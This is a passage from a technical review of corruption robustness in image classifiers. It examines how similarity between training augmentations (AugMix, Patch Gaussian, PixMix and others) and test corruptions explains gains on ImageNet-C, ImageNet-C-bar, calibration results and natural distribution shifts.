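To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare transforms rather than pictures. They used a 40-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without any of the augmentations under study. For a picture $x$, let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, just before it computes the logits. The feature vector of a transform $t$ is the average change it causes in those values over a fixed set of pictures $D$:

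$$f(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr]$$

Two transforms are similar if their feature vectors are close together, even if they alter individual pixels in different ways.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms at random, and so does a corruption such as fog. The minimal sample distance (MSD) is the distance from the corruption's average feature vector to the closest of a large sample $A$ of augmentations:

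$$\mathrm{MSD} = \min_{a \in A}\,\bigl\| f(a) - \bar f_c \bigr\|, \qquad \bar f_c = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[f(c)]$$

Mintun and colleagues used 100 images, 100 random versions of each corruption and 100,000 augmentations. They computed the distance at each of the five severities and averaged the results.

It might seem more natural to compare the average augmentation with the average corruption. They showed why this doesn't work by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. If a share $q$ of the training transforms is impulse noise, the average feature vector of the mixture is $q\,\bar f_{\text{noise}} + (1-q)\,\bar f_{\text{blur}}$, and its distance from impulse noise is

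$$(1-q)\,\bigl\|\bar f_{\text{blur}} - \bar f_{\text{noise}}\bigr\|$$

This distance grows linearly as the share of noise falls, reaching 95% of its maximum at $q = 0.05$. But the network's error stayed low until the share was close to zero, so the large distance at $q = 0.05$ would wrongly imply that training has become almost useless for impulse noise. The MSD also stayed low, because 5% of 100,000 transforms is still 5,000 examples of impulse noise, and the closest of them is about as close as before.

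Mintun and colleagues attribute the result to networks' ability to learn from rare examples. They train each network on about 5 million altered pictures, so an augmentation that appears 1% of the time still appears 50,000 times. This makes broad augmentation schemes hard to judge by their averages. AugMix's average picture may look unlike any of the 15 corruptions, while a few of its blends look like motion blur and a few others like impulse noise.

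### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

A scheme can include or leave out each of AugMix's nine operations, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption and compared the error with the scheme's MSD. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes have the same order on both measures and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

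| Family | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | Motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, frosted glass 0.69 |
| Weather | Fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Elastic 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Computing the distances with a different type of network gave a similar pattern, but most of the correlations were slightly lower.

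Brightness was the clearest failure. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot between pictures, so an average over pictures may represent it badly. There may also be little to predict, because brightness hardly hurts networks. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments by Yin and colleagues, ordinary training reached 95% accuracy on brightened images and 96% on clean ones. Because the figure for JPEG is low, MSD lends little support to Rusak and colleagues' suspicion about posterizing, but it doesn't refute it.

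An augmentation can bring a training scheme closer to one corruption while barely changing its distance to another. Solarizing with a threshold of 50, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, turns a dark grey pixel of 60 into a bright one of 195. Impulse noise also puts bright pixels where they don't belong, and schemes that included solarizing had a much lower MSD to impulse noise but were hardly any closer to motion blur. Schemes that included horizontal shifting were closer to motion blur, but their distance to impulse noise was about the same.

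The 512 schemes are combinations of the same nine ingredients, so the test provides much less independent evidence than one with 512 unrelated augmentations would. For example, half of the schemes include solarizing, so the correlation of 0.90 for impulse noise may rest largely on the difference between schemes with and without it.

Published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and, less obviously, to frosted glass, which randomly swaps neighbouring pixels and so produces something like noise. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus, partly because Mintun and colleagues deliberately left in its overlapping operations for this comparison. AutoAugment's result on fog did not fit the trend.

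### The overlapping score

MSD estimates similarity from a network's reaction to two transforms. It is also possible to train on one corruption and see how much this helps with another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, do this in both directions. They define a network's robustness to a corruption, $R$, as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. They then train three identical networks: one on clean images only (0), one with corruption 1 added (1) and one with corruption 2 added (2). With the network as superscript and the test corruption as subscript, the overlapping score is

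$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{(1)}_{2} - R^{(0)}_{2}}{R^{(2)}_{2} - R^{(0)}_{2}} + \frac{R^{(2)}_{1} - R^{(0)}_{1}}{R^{(1)}_{1} - R^{(0)}_{1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the test corruption itself. The score is 1 for a corruption paired with itself and 0 if neither helps with the other.

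In Vasiljevic and colleagues' blur experiments, for example, training on mild defocus brought 21% of the benefit on strongly blurred images that training on strong defocus did. Training on strong defocus brought 48% of the benefit on mildly blurred images that training on mild defocus did, so the overlapping score is about 0.34. Because the score averages the two directions, it doesn't show the difference between them. It also can't go below zero, so it doesn't show when training on one corruption worsens performance on another.

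Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of the ImageNet classes and two types of network, which gave very similar results. The three noises overlapped strongly with one another, and all the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped substantially. ImageNet-C therefore tests much the same ability several times. To see whether this affects published methods, they compared the eight noise, blur and pixelation corruptions with the other seven. They also added two corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15: a single-shade border around the image and a single-shade square that hides part of it. The figures are error relative to AlexNet's, in percent.

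| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Hidden square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Generated noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All three methods gained less on the seven corruptions that overlap less. AugMix gained 8 points instead of 15, generated noise 5 instead of 21, and DeepAugment 10 instead of 22. These corruptions also left slightly less room for improvement. On the two unrelated corruptions, generated noise and DeepAugment did worse than ordinary training. AugMix did 3 points better than ordinary training on borders and no better on hidden squares. Its shifts and rotations leave blank strips at the edges of a picture, which may have prepared the model for borders.

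In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. Most categories were intuitive, such as blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. They then tested 21 networks that others had trained in many ways. Robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. Overlap is therefore not limited to networks trained on one corruption at a time.

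### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues tried to explain in terms of spatial frequencies why training with noise helps with pixelation and frosted glass but not with fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, mostly obscures the high ones. Blur removes the high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low ones.

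For a corruption $C$, they measured the share of the change that is high-frequency, where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(x) - x)\|^2}{\|C(x) - x\|^2}$$

Noise training tended to help more when this share was larger. They suggest that noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on coarse structure instead. If that is right, removing fine detail should have similar effects. They tested this by placing a filter that passes only low frequencies in front of a network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

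| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise in training | Low-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Frosted glass | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |

The filtered network improved and worsened on the same corruptions as the noise-trained network, although it never saw noise in training. This supports the frequency account better than a correlation would, because Yin and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. Rusak and colleagues' gains on ImageNet-C also fit this account, although performance fell much less on fog in their experiment and did not fall on contrast, perhaps because half of every batch was clean. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) also describes noise injection as particularly useful against high-frequency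 corruptions.

The account fails for fog, however. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same energy at each frequency as the fog corruption and trained a network on it. If matching frequencies were enough, accuracy on fog should have risen. Instead, it fell from 74% to 46% on the densest fog and from 96% to 91% on the lightest. The network did become more resistant to low-frequency patterns added to an image. Yin and colleagues suspect that networks can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because coarse structure carries most of the information in natural images. Two transforms can also have the same frequencies but look quite different, as random blotches and an even haze do.

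### Evidence about cause

MSD and error could be correlated even if similarity had no effect. Adding an operation to a scheme rarely moves its closest sample much farther from a corruption, since the scheme can still produce nearly everything it produced before. It also makes the training images more varied, which might lower error on its own. Schemes with many operations would then have low MSD and low error. The results for solarizing and shifting count against this being the whole explanation, because each operation brought schemes closer to one corruption and not to the other.

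Mintun and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in one experiment. They drew 100,000 AugMix transforms, sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and trained networks on fixed subsets, without the consistency loss. About 1,000 transforms chosen at random worked as well as unrestricted AugMix. About 100 of the most similar transforms were enough to beat it, but only by around 1 point. With the least similar transforms, accuracy fell by about 5 points.

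Similarity therefore seems to matter when the number of transforms is the same. But the least similar transforms may also be the most extreme, which could hurt training by making objects hard to recognize. The loss of 5 points is also modest. On the same type of network, Hendrycks and colleagues measured errors of 26.9% with ordinary training and 13.1% with AugMix's blended chains. If using the least similar transforms raises the 13.1% error to about 18%, well over half of the improvement remains. Some of that may come from the similarity these transforms still have to the test corruptions, and some from a benefit that doesn't depend on similarity.

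*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reviews several earlier proposed explanations for such gains, for example that augmentation makes networks use both low and high frequencies, or that mixup widens the gap between differently labeled examples. It notes that most of these explanations are either purely empirical or limited to particular augmentations.

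MSD's definition of similarity also limits what it can explain. Two transforms count as similar if they disturb a trained network's last layer in the same way, so the measure already contains information about how networks respond to corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also found that some of the effect doesn't require learning new features. Many networks rescale their internal signals with averages and variances stored during training. When the researchers replaced only these statistics with those of augmented images and left the weights unchanged, MSD still predicted the error, though less well.

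Similarity affects calibration indirectly, because training on images similar to the test corruptions can raise confidence as well as accuracy. After Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned their network on sharp images and four strengths of defocus, its accuracy on strong defocus rose from 61% to 87%. The entropy of its predictions, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes, fell from 3.8 to 1.7, so the network also became more certain. We can't tell from these figures whether its confidence or its accuracy rose more.

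A correlation with similarity also doesn't show whether a network has learned a narrow skill or a general one. A network trained on overlaid, shifted copies may have learned to recognize objects with smeared edges, which would help with any photograph taken with an unsteady hand, or it may have learned only to cope with the patterns that AugMix and the benchmark's motion blur have in common. Both would give the same low error on CIFAR-10-C, so Mintun and colleagues built test sets from corruptions that look as little as possible like the original 15.

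## How much of the gain survives on dissimilar corruptions?

On ImageNet, AugMix keeps about 60% of its error reduction when the test corruptions look different from the usual 15, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about 13%. These shares come from ImageNet-C-bar, which Mintun and colleagues built for this purpose, and depend heavily on which corruptions it contains. There is much less evidence on calibration, but in the most detailed comparison, mixup kept all of its gain on CIFAR-10 and AugMix kept about three-quarters.

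### The construction of ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns found online. The corruptions included warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They made ten severities of each, all mild enough for a person to recognize the subject, and then had to choose ten corruptions with five severities each.

They couldn't simply choose the most distant ones. Strong distortions tend to be far from everything, so this would have selected the hardest corruptions, and every method would have looked worse on the new benchmark. They therefore considered only sets of ten on which a network with ordinary training had nearly the same error as on ImageNet-C, within one percentage point. They sampled 100,000 such sets and computed each one's distance from ImageNet-C:

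$$d = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N}\;\min_{c' \in O}\,\bigl\|\bar f_c - \bar f_{c'}\bigr\|$$

Here $N$ contains the new corruptions at each severity, $O$ contains the original ones, and $\bar f_c$ is the average feature vector of corruption $c$, as in the MSD. Because of the minimum, a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from all the original ones. Mintun and colleagues ranked the 30 candidates by their average contribution to this distance and kept the top ten. They fixed the procedure before looking at results for any augmentation, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method fail.

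They repeated the process for CIFAR-10. Both benchmarks contain blue sample noise (scattered dark pixels), brown noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. ImageNet-C-bar adds plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves and caustic refraction. CIFAR-10-C-bar adds lines, ripples, circular motion blur, a pinch-and-twirl warp and transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates the colours.

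### The share of the error reduction that survives

The surviving share is a method's gain over ordinary training on C-bar, divided by its gain on the original benchmark:

$$\text{share} = \frac{E^{\,\overline{C}}_{\text{ordinary}} - E^{\,\overline{C}}_{\text{method}}}{E^{\,C}_{\text{ordinary}} - E^{\,C}_{\text{method}}}$$

The table applies this to the error rates that Mintun and colleagues measured. The Stylized-ImageNet augmentation repaints training pictures in other styles, and generated noise is the method of Rusak and colleagues.

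| Training | Error on C | Gain | Error on C-bar | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 3.1 | 55.7% | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 5.7 | 55.8% | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 8.8 | 56.6% | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 8.9 | 52.4% | 5.3 | 60% |
| Generated noise | 48.8% | 9.3 | 53.9% | 3.8 | 41% |
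| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 11.5 | 51.0% | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 17.1 | 48.3% | 9.4 | 55% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 27.0% | | 27.1% | | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 7.6 | 21.0% | 6.1 | 80% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 10.0 | 23.8% | 3.3 | 33% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 15.9 | 16.0% | 11.1 | 70% |

Every augmentation lost part of its gain on C-bar. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was more than 4 points better on C-bar. Generated noise was slightly ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C and behind it on C-bar. Models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that C-bar isn't simply harder than ImageNet-C.

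Some of the shares are imprecise. AutoAugment's 65% on ImageNet comes from gains of 3.1 and 2.0 points, and the errors used to calculate those gains varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs. The results for generated noise and for each version of DeepAugment come from a single network that other researchers had trained with different settings, so the gains may not be due to augmentation alone.

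### The effect of individual corruptions

AugMix's average gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes mostly from three of the ten corruptions. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix lowered error by 25 points on blue sample noise, 12 on single-frequency noise and 8 on concentric sine waves. On the other seven, the average gain was about 1 point, and AugMix did slightly worse than ordinary training on plasma and brown noise.

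Mintun and colleagues calculated that without blue sample noise and checkerboard, AugMix would have an error of 54.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. It would then keep only about a third of its gain. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, at 57.3% and 57.2%, would keep almost none of theirs. But leaving out plasma and brown noise instead would raise the share AugMix keeps to 77%. The 60% figure is therefore specific to these ten corruptions.

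There is a good reason to leave out blue sample noise, which Mintun and colleagues acknowledge is conceptually similar to impulse noise, one of the original 15. They also acknowledge that the large distance between the two may be a failure of their measure, which they suggest may be reacting to the difference between bright pixels in impulse noise and dark ones in blue sample noise. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue sample noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, which accounts for its entire average gain on C-bar. Over the other nine corruptions it did no better than ordinary training, partly because its error on chromatic aberration rose from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix, by contrast, lowered the error on all ten CIFAR-10 corruptions except brown noise, and would keep about 55% of its gain without blue sample noise.

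DeepAugment with AugMix had similarly uneven results on ImageNet, cutting the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but on inverse sparkles by only about 2. Inverse sparkles are still difficult for some newer networks. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small vision transformers correctly classified fewer than 20% of images with this corruption at the highest severity.

### Inflated gains or partial generalization

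These results support the overlap objection, since AugMix's 8.9-point gain on ImageNet-C shrank on unfamiliar corruptions. They also count against the objection's most extreme version, that augmentation only prepares a network for the benchmark, because AugMix and DeepAugment still reduced errors on C-bar. Mintun and colleagues consider this a reason for optimism.

However, the surviving gain may also come from similarity. Mintun and colleagues selected the new corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, not from the augmentations. When they repeated their analysis on CIFAR-10-C-bar, a training scheme's distance to a corruption (its MSD) still predicted the error well for many of the new corruptions. They think broad schemes such as AugMix do better because, among so many different transforms, a few are likely to resemble any new corruption. Users would still benefit from this, but not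 on corruptions that resemble none of the transforms.

Overlap may not explain all of the lost gain. Stylized-ImageNet lost two-thirds of its advantage although its pictures look unlike any of the original corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly changes texture and so helps most with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in C-bar. Patch Gaussian and generated noise could also help most with high-frequency corruptions, given what Yin and colleagues found about noise training. Moving from C to C-bar thus changes the mix of frequencies as well as the similarity to the augmentations. The distance used to select C-bar's corruptions also relies on the same kind of features as MSD, so it may share MSD's weakness on brightness.

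*PRIME* (2021) shows how hard it is to separate breadth from overlap. It applies random filters, smooth warps and colour changes, then blends the results much as AugMix does. None of these steps adds noise, yet on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the random colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27% to 67%. The paper attributes such gains largely to blending, which can produce images that look like the test corruptions.

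The PRIME paper measured this resemblance by making 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It then found the distance from each corrupted copy of a picture to the closest altered version, in the feature space of a separate network. The average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, compared with 0.0254 for the unaltered pictures. PRIME also had a lower mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C (57.5% against 65.3%), and the paper suggests that the greater similarity may be the reason. A better ImageNet-C score could therefore come from covering more kinds of distortion, from more closely matching the benchmark's 15 corruptions, or from both.

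Mintun and colleagues recommend developing methods on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provided for development are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose well.

### Corruptions that depend on depth

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduced another test set, ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions are meant to be more realistic, not as dissimilar as possible. Most of them use an estimate of how far each part of the scene is from the camera. For example, the fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance, but in ImageNet-3DCC a pixel at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of its original colour and takes the rest from the fog, so distant objects fade more.

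The ranking of augmentations changed here too. Generated noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed similarly on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. The general trends were still similar, unsurprisingly, since both benchmarks contain fog, motion blur and poor focus.

A related experiment in the same paper used networks that estimate which way each surface in a scene faces. Training one on flat corruptions cut its error by 10% on those corruptions and by only 3% on depth-based ones, but by 17% on realistic focus blur made with professional video software. Training on flat corruptions can therefore prepare a network for some realistic ones, even when the average gain on a new benchmark is small.

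### Calibration on C-bar

The results so far are all error rates, which don't show how calibration changes. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed comparison of augmentations by calibration on C-bar.

PixMix first applies an ordinary operation, such as rotation, to a training picture with 50% probability. It then blends the picture up to four times, each time with either an altered copy of itself or an image from a fixed collection, by adding or multiplying pixel values. The collection contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made to activate particular neurons strongly. The picture's label doesn't change.

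They trained 40-layer Wide ResNets on the CIFAR datasets, using AugMix without its consistency loss. The table gives the RMS calibration error and the share of each method's calibration gain that remains on dissimilar corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Share | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7% | 22.4% | | 31.2% | 30.9% | |
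| AutoAugment | 14.8% | 16.6% | 73% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 129% |
| Mixup | 12.1% | 10.9% | 108% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 99% |
| AugMix | 9.4% | 12.6% | 74% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 68% |
| PixMix | 3.7% | 5.3% | 90% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 95% |

Mixup kept its whole calibration gain on both datasets. This is consistent with the gain coming mainly from softened labels, whose effect doesn't depend on what the corruption looks like. But mixup again did worse than ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images (12.5% against 6.4%). The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which removed mixup's advantage on the original CIFAR corruptions.

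AugMix lost between a quarter and a third of its calibration gain, about the same as its loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its error was 4.0 points higher on C-bar than on C, and its calibration error was 3.2 points higher. The network's confidence apparently did not fall enough to reflect most of its additional mistakes. On C-bar, AugMix kept a calibration gain of 9.8 points and an accuracy gain of 10.0 points, so higher accuracy could again explain all of the calibration gain.

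On CIFAR-10-C-bar, PixMix cut the error by 12.8 points and the calibration error by 17.1, so higher accuracy alone can't account for the better calibration. Its confidence on corrupted images probably fell as well. But PixMix also reduced its calibration error on clean images, from 6.4% to 2.6%, which makes it a better candidate than mixup for a calibration gain that extends to new corruptions.

On ImageNet, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network with each method, with these RMS calibration errors:

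| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Generated noise | 7.0% | 10.3% | 19.3% |
| AugMix | 4.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| AutoAugment | 3.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| Mixup | 5.8% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 4.2% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| PixMix | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Comparing absolute gains would be misleading here, because ordinary training starts from a much higher calibration error on C-bar, which leaves more room for improvement. AugMix reduced the error by 2.8 points on C and 5.7 on C-bar, which are relative reductions of 23% and 28%. Mixup reduced it by 39% on C and 36% on C-bar, while generated noise reduced it by 14% on C but only 7% on C-bar. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues list the noise-based methods separately because those methods sometimes nearly overlap with the test corruptions and so may have an unfair advantage.

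The difference in starting points also shows that matching two benchmarks by error doesn't match them by calibration. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared pretrained networks with AlexNet. A 50-layer ResNet's error was 68% of AlexNet's on ImageNet-C and 69% on C-bar, but its ECE was 1.14 times AlexNet's on ImageNet-C and 1.51 times on C-bar. The ECE ratio was higher on C-bar for 14 of the 24 networks. They did not compare augmentations, so their results don't measure how much of a calibration gain survives.

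PixMix's strong results on ImageNet-C-bar may reflect overlap between its training images and the test corruptions. Its error fell most on concentric sine waves (from 86% to 48%), single-frequency noise (80% to 47%) and plasma noise (77% to 48%), all of which lay a pattern over the picture. PixMix also trains on pictures overlaid with patterns, including visualizations of a network's early layers, which often contain regular stripes. Its error fell much less on caustic refraction (48% to 44%) and Perlin noise (41% to 37%). Corruptions that differ from ImageNet-C can still resemble a new augmentation, so C-bar isn't a neutral test for every method.

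Later work adds little evidence on calibration, because studies that use C-bar tend to measure accuracy, and calibration studies tend to use the original corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports accuracy and mCE for a training method on ImageNet-C, C-bar and 3DCC. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports accuracy on the C and C-bar versions of three datasets. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) reports calibration errors on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, and *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Researchers who already test on C-bar could compute ECE and the Brier score from the same predictions.

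## Do the gains carry over to shifts that occur naturally?

Some of the accuracy gains carry over. AugMix and DeepAugment reduce errors on real blurry photographs and on drawings of familiar objects, but on storefronts in another country AugMix reduces errors only slightly and DeepAugment increases them. There is less evidence on calibration. On images from new hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions, mixup lowered ECE, mostly by lowering confidence, while AugMix raised ECE. AugMix also made the networks far less accurate there, probably because its settings were unsuitable.

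A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that arises from how the data were collected, for instance because a hospital uses a different scanner. Because no program produced the shift, nobody can specify exactly how it changed each image or remove the matching operation from the training augmentations.

### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had made earlier by repeating the collection of ImageNet's test images; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and two sets of video frames.

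Networks that do better on ImageNet's own test images nearly always do better on these sets too, so a training method can raise accuracy on shifted images just by making the network better in general. To control for this, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks with ordinary training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

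$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is the line's prediction of accuracy on the shifted data. Suppose the line predicts 65% for networks with a standard accuracy of 76%. A network with that standard accuracy that gets 67% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 2 points. If its standard accuracy were higher, it might have no effective robustness, because the line would also predict a higher accuracy on the shifted data.

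For 50-layer networks, they report these figures:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |

The augmentations raised accuracy on corruptions by 7 to 17 points but changed effective robustness by at most 1.5 points. Two other 50-layer networks with ordinary training in the same collection had effective robustness of −0.6 and −0.4, so mixup and AugMix are indistinguishable from ordinary training on this measure. DeepAugment did slightly better. Among networks at least as accurate as these, the highest value was about 2 points, for one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. AugMix can still raise accuracy on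 ImageNetV2 a little because it raises standard accuracy, a benefit that effective robustness excludes by design.

Across all the networks that used a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was close to zero for ObjectNet (0.06) and ImageNet-A (0.02), a set of photographs chosen because a 50-layer network had misclassified them, but it was 0.60 and 0.50 for the two sets of video frames. Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial distortions is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. This fits their results on photographs better than their results on video frames.

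They also looked for single corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the average does. Robustness to brightness changes was one of the best predictors, with a correlation of 0.56 on ImageNetV2 in one version of the test. But a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3, about the same as its baseline's −0.4, so training on a corruption that predicts natural robustness doesn't necessarily help.

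### Blurry photographs, drawings and storefronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues argue that gains on artificial corruptions can transfer. They built four test sets of unmodified images:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr, in 100 ImageNet classes.
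- StreetView StoreFronts has shops sorted into 20 types of business. The training images come from North America in 2019, and the test images change the country, the year or the camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed has clothes that appear at other sizes, angles or zoom levels than in training, or that are hidden to a different degree.

The table gives error rates for 50-layer networks and, for comparison, an ordinary network with 152 layers.

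| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 58.7% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 56.9% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
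| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary, 152 layers | 6.8% | 58.7% | 54.3% | not tested | not tested |

Real Blurry Images comes closest to a direct check on ImageNet-C, since four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are blurs. On those four, AugMix lowered the average error from 65% to 54%, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it to 45%. Both also helped on real blur, but by only 4.3 and 7.0 points, which is 39% and 35% of their gains on artificial blur. These percentages are rough, because 1,000 images give each error rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the real photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways other than blur.

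The results were much weaker on storefronts, where Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues compared ordinary training only with the four single augmentations. Every network's error rate doubled on French storefronts. AugMix's error was 1.3 points lower than ordinary training's in France, but it was already 0.6 points lower in North America. DeepAugment did worse than ordinary training in both places. A different year or an older camera raised the ordinary network's error by less than 1.5 points, so augmentation had little room to improve it. On DeepFashion Remixed, where a higher score is better, AugMix raised the average score on the shifted sets from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score on familiar conditions even more, from 77.6 to 80.4. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues conclude that the methods help when texture and fine image detail change, but not when geography does.

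The two papers differ mainly in what they conclude from the data. AugMix cut the error by 5.0 points on ImageNet-R and by 0.8 points on ordinary photographs. Using 152 layers instead of 50, without any special augmentation, cut the two errors by 5.2 and 1.1 points. AugMix's gain on renditions is therefore close to that of a generally better network, and the two are practically tied on real blur. AugMix alone provides little effective robustness on either set.

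DeepAugment with AugMix, by contrast, lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their tests and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination. Some networks with more training data reached up to 29.1 points, though Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues point out that such networks may have seen many renditions in training. In their own test, ten times the usual labeled data, drawn from a collection that resembles ImageNet, gained only 1.1 points.

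ImageNetV2 may also be an unsuitable test for augmentation. Networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes most of this loss to statistical bias in how the new images were selected. Correcting for that bias reduces the loss to 3.6 points. If that is right, the shift itself causes only a small loss for augmentation to reduce.

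### Similarity between corruptions and natural shifts

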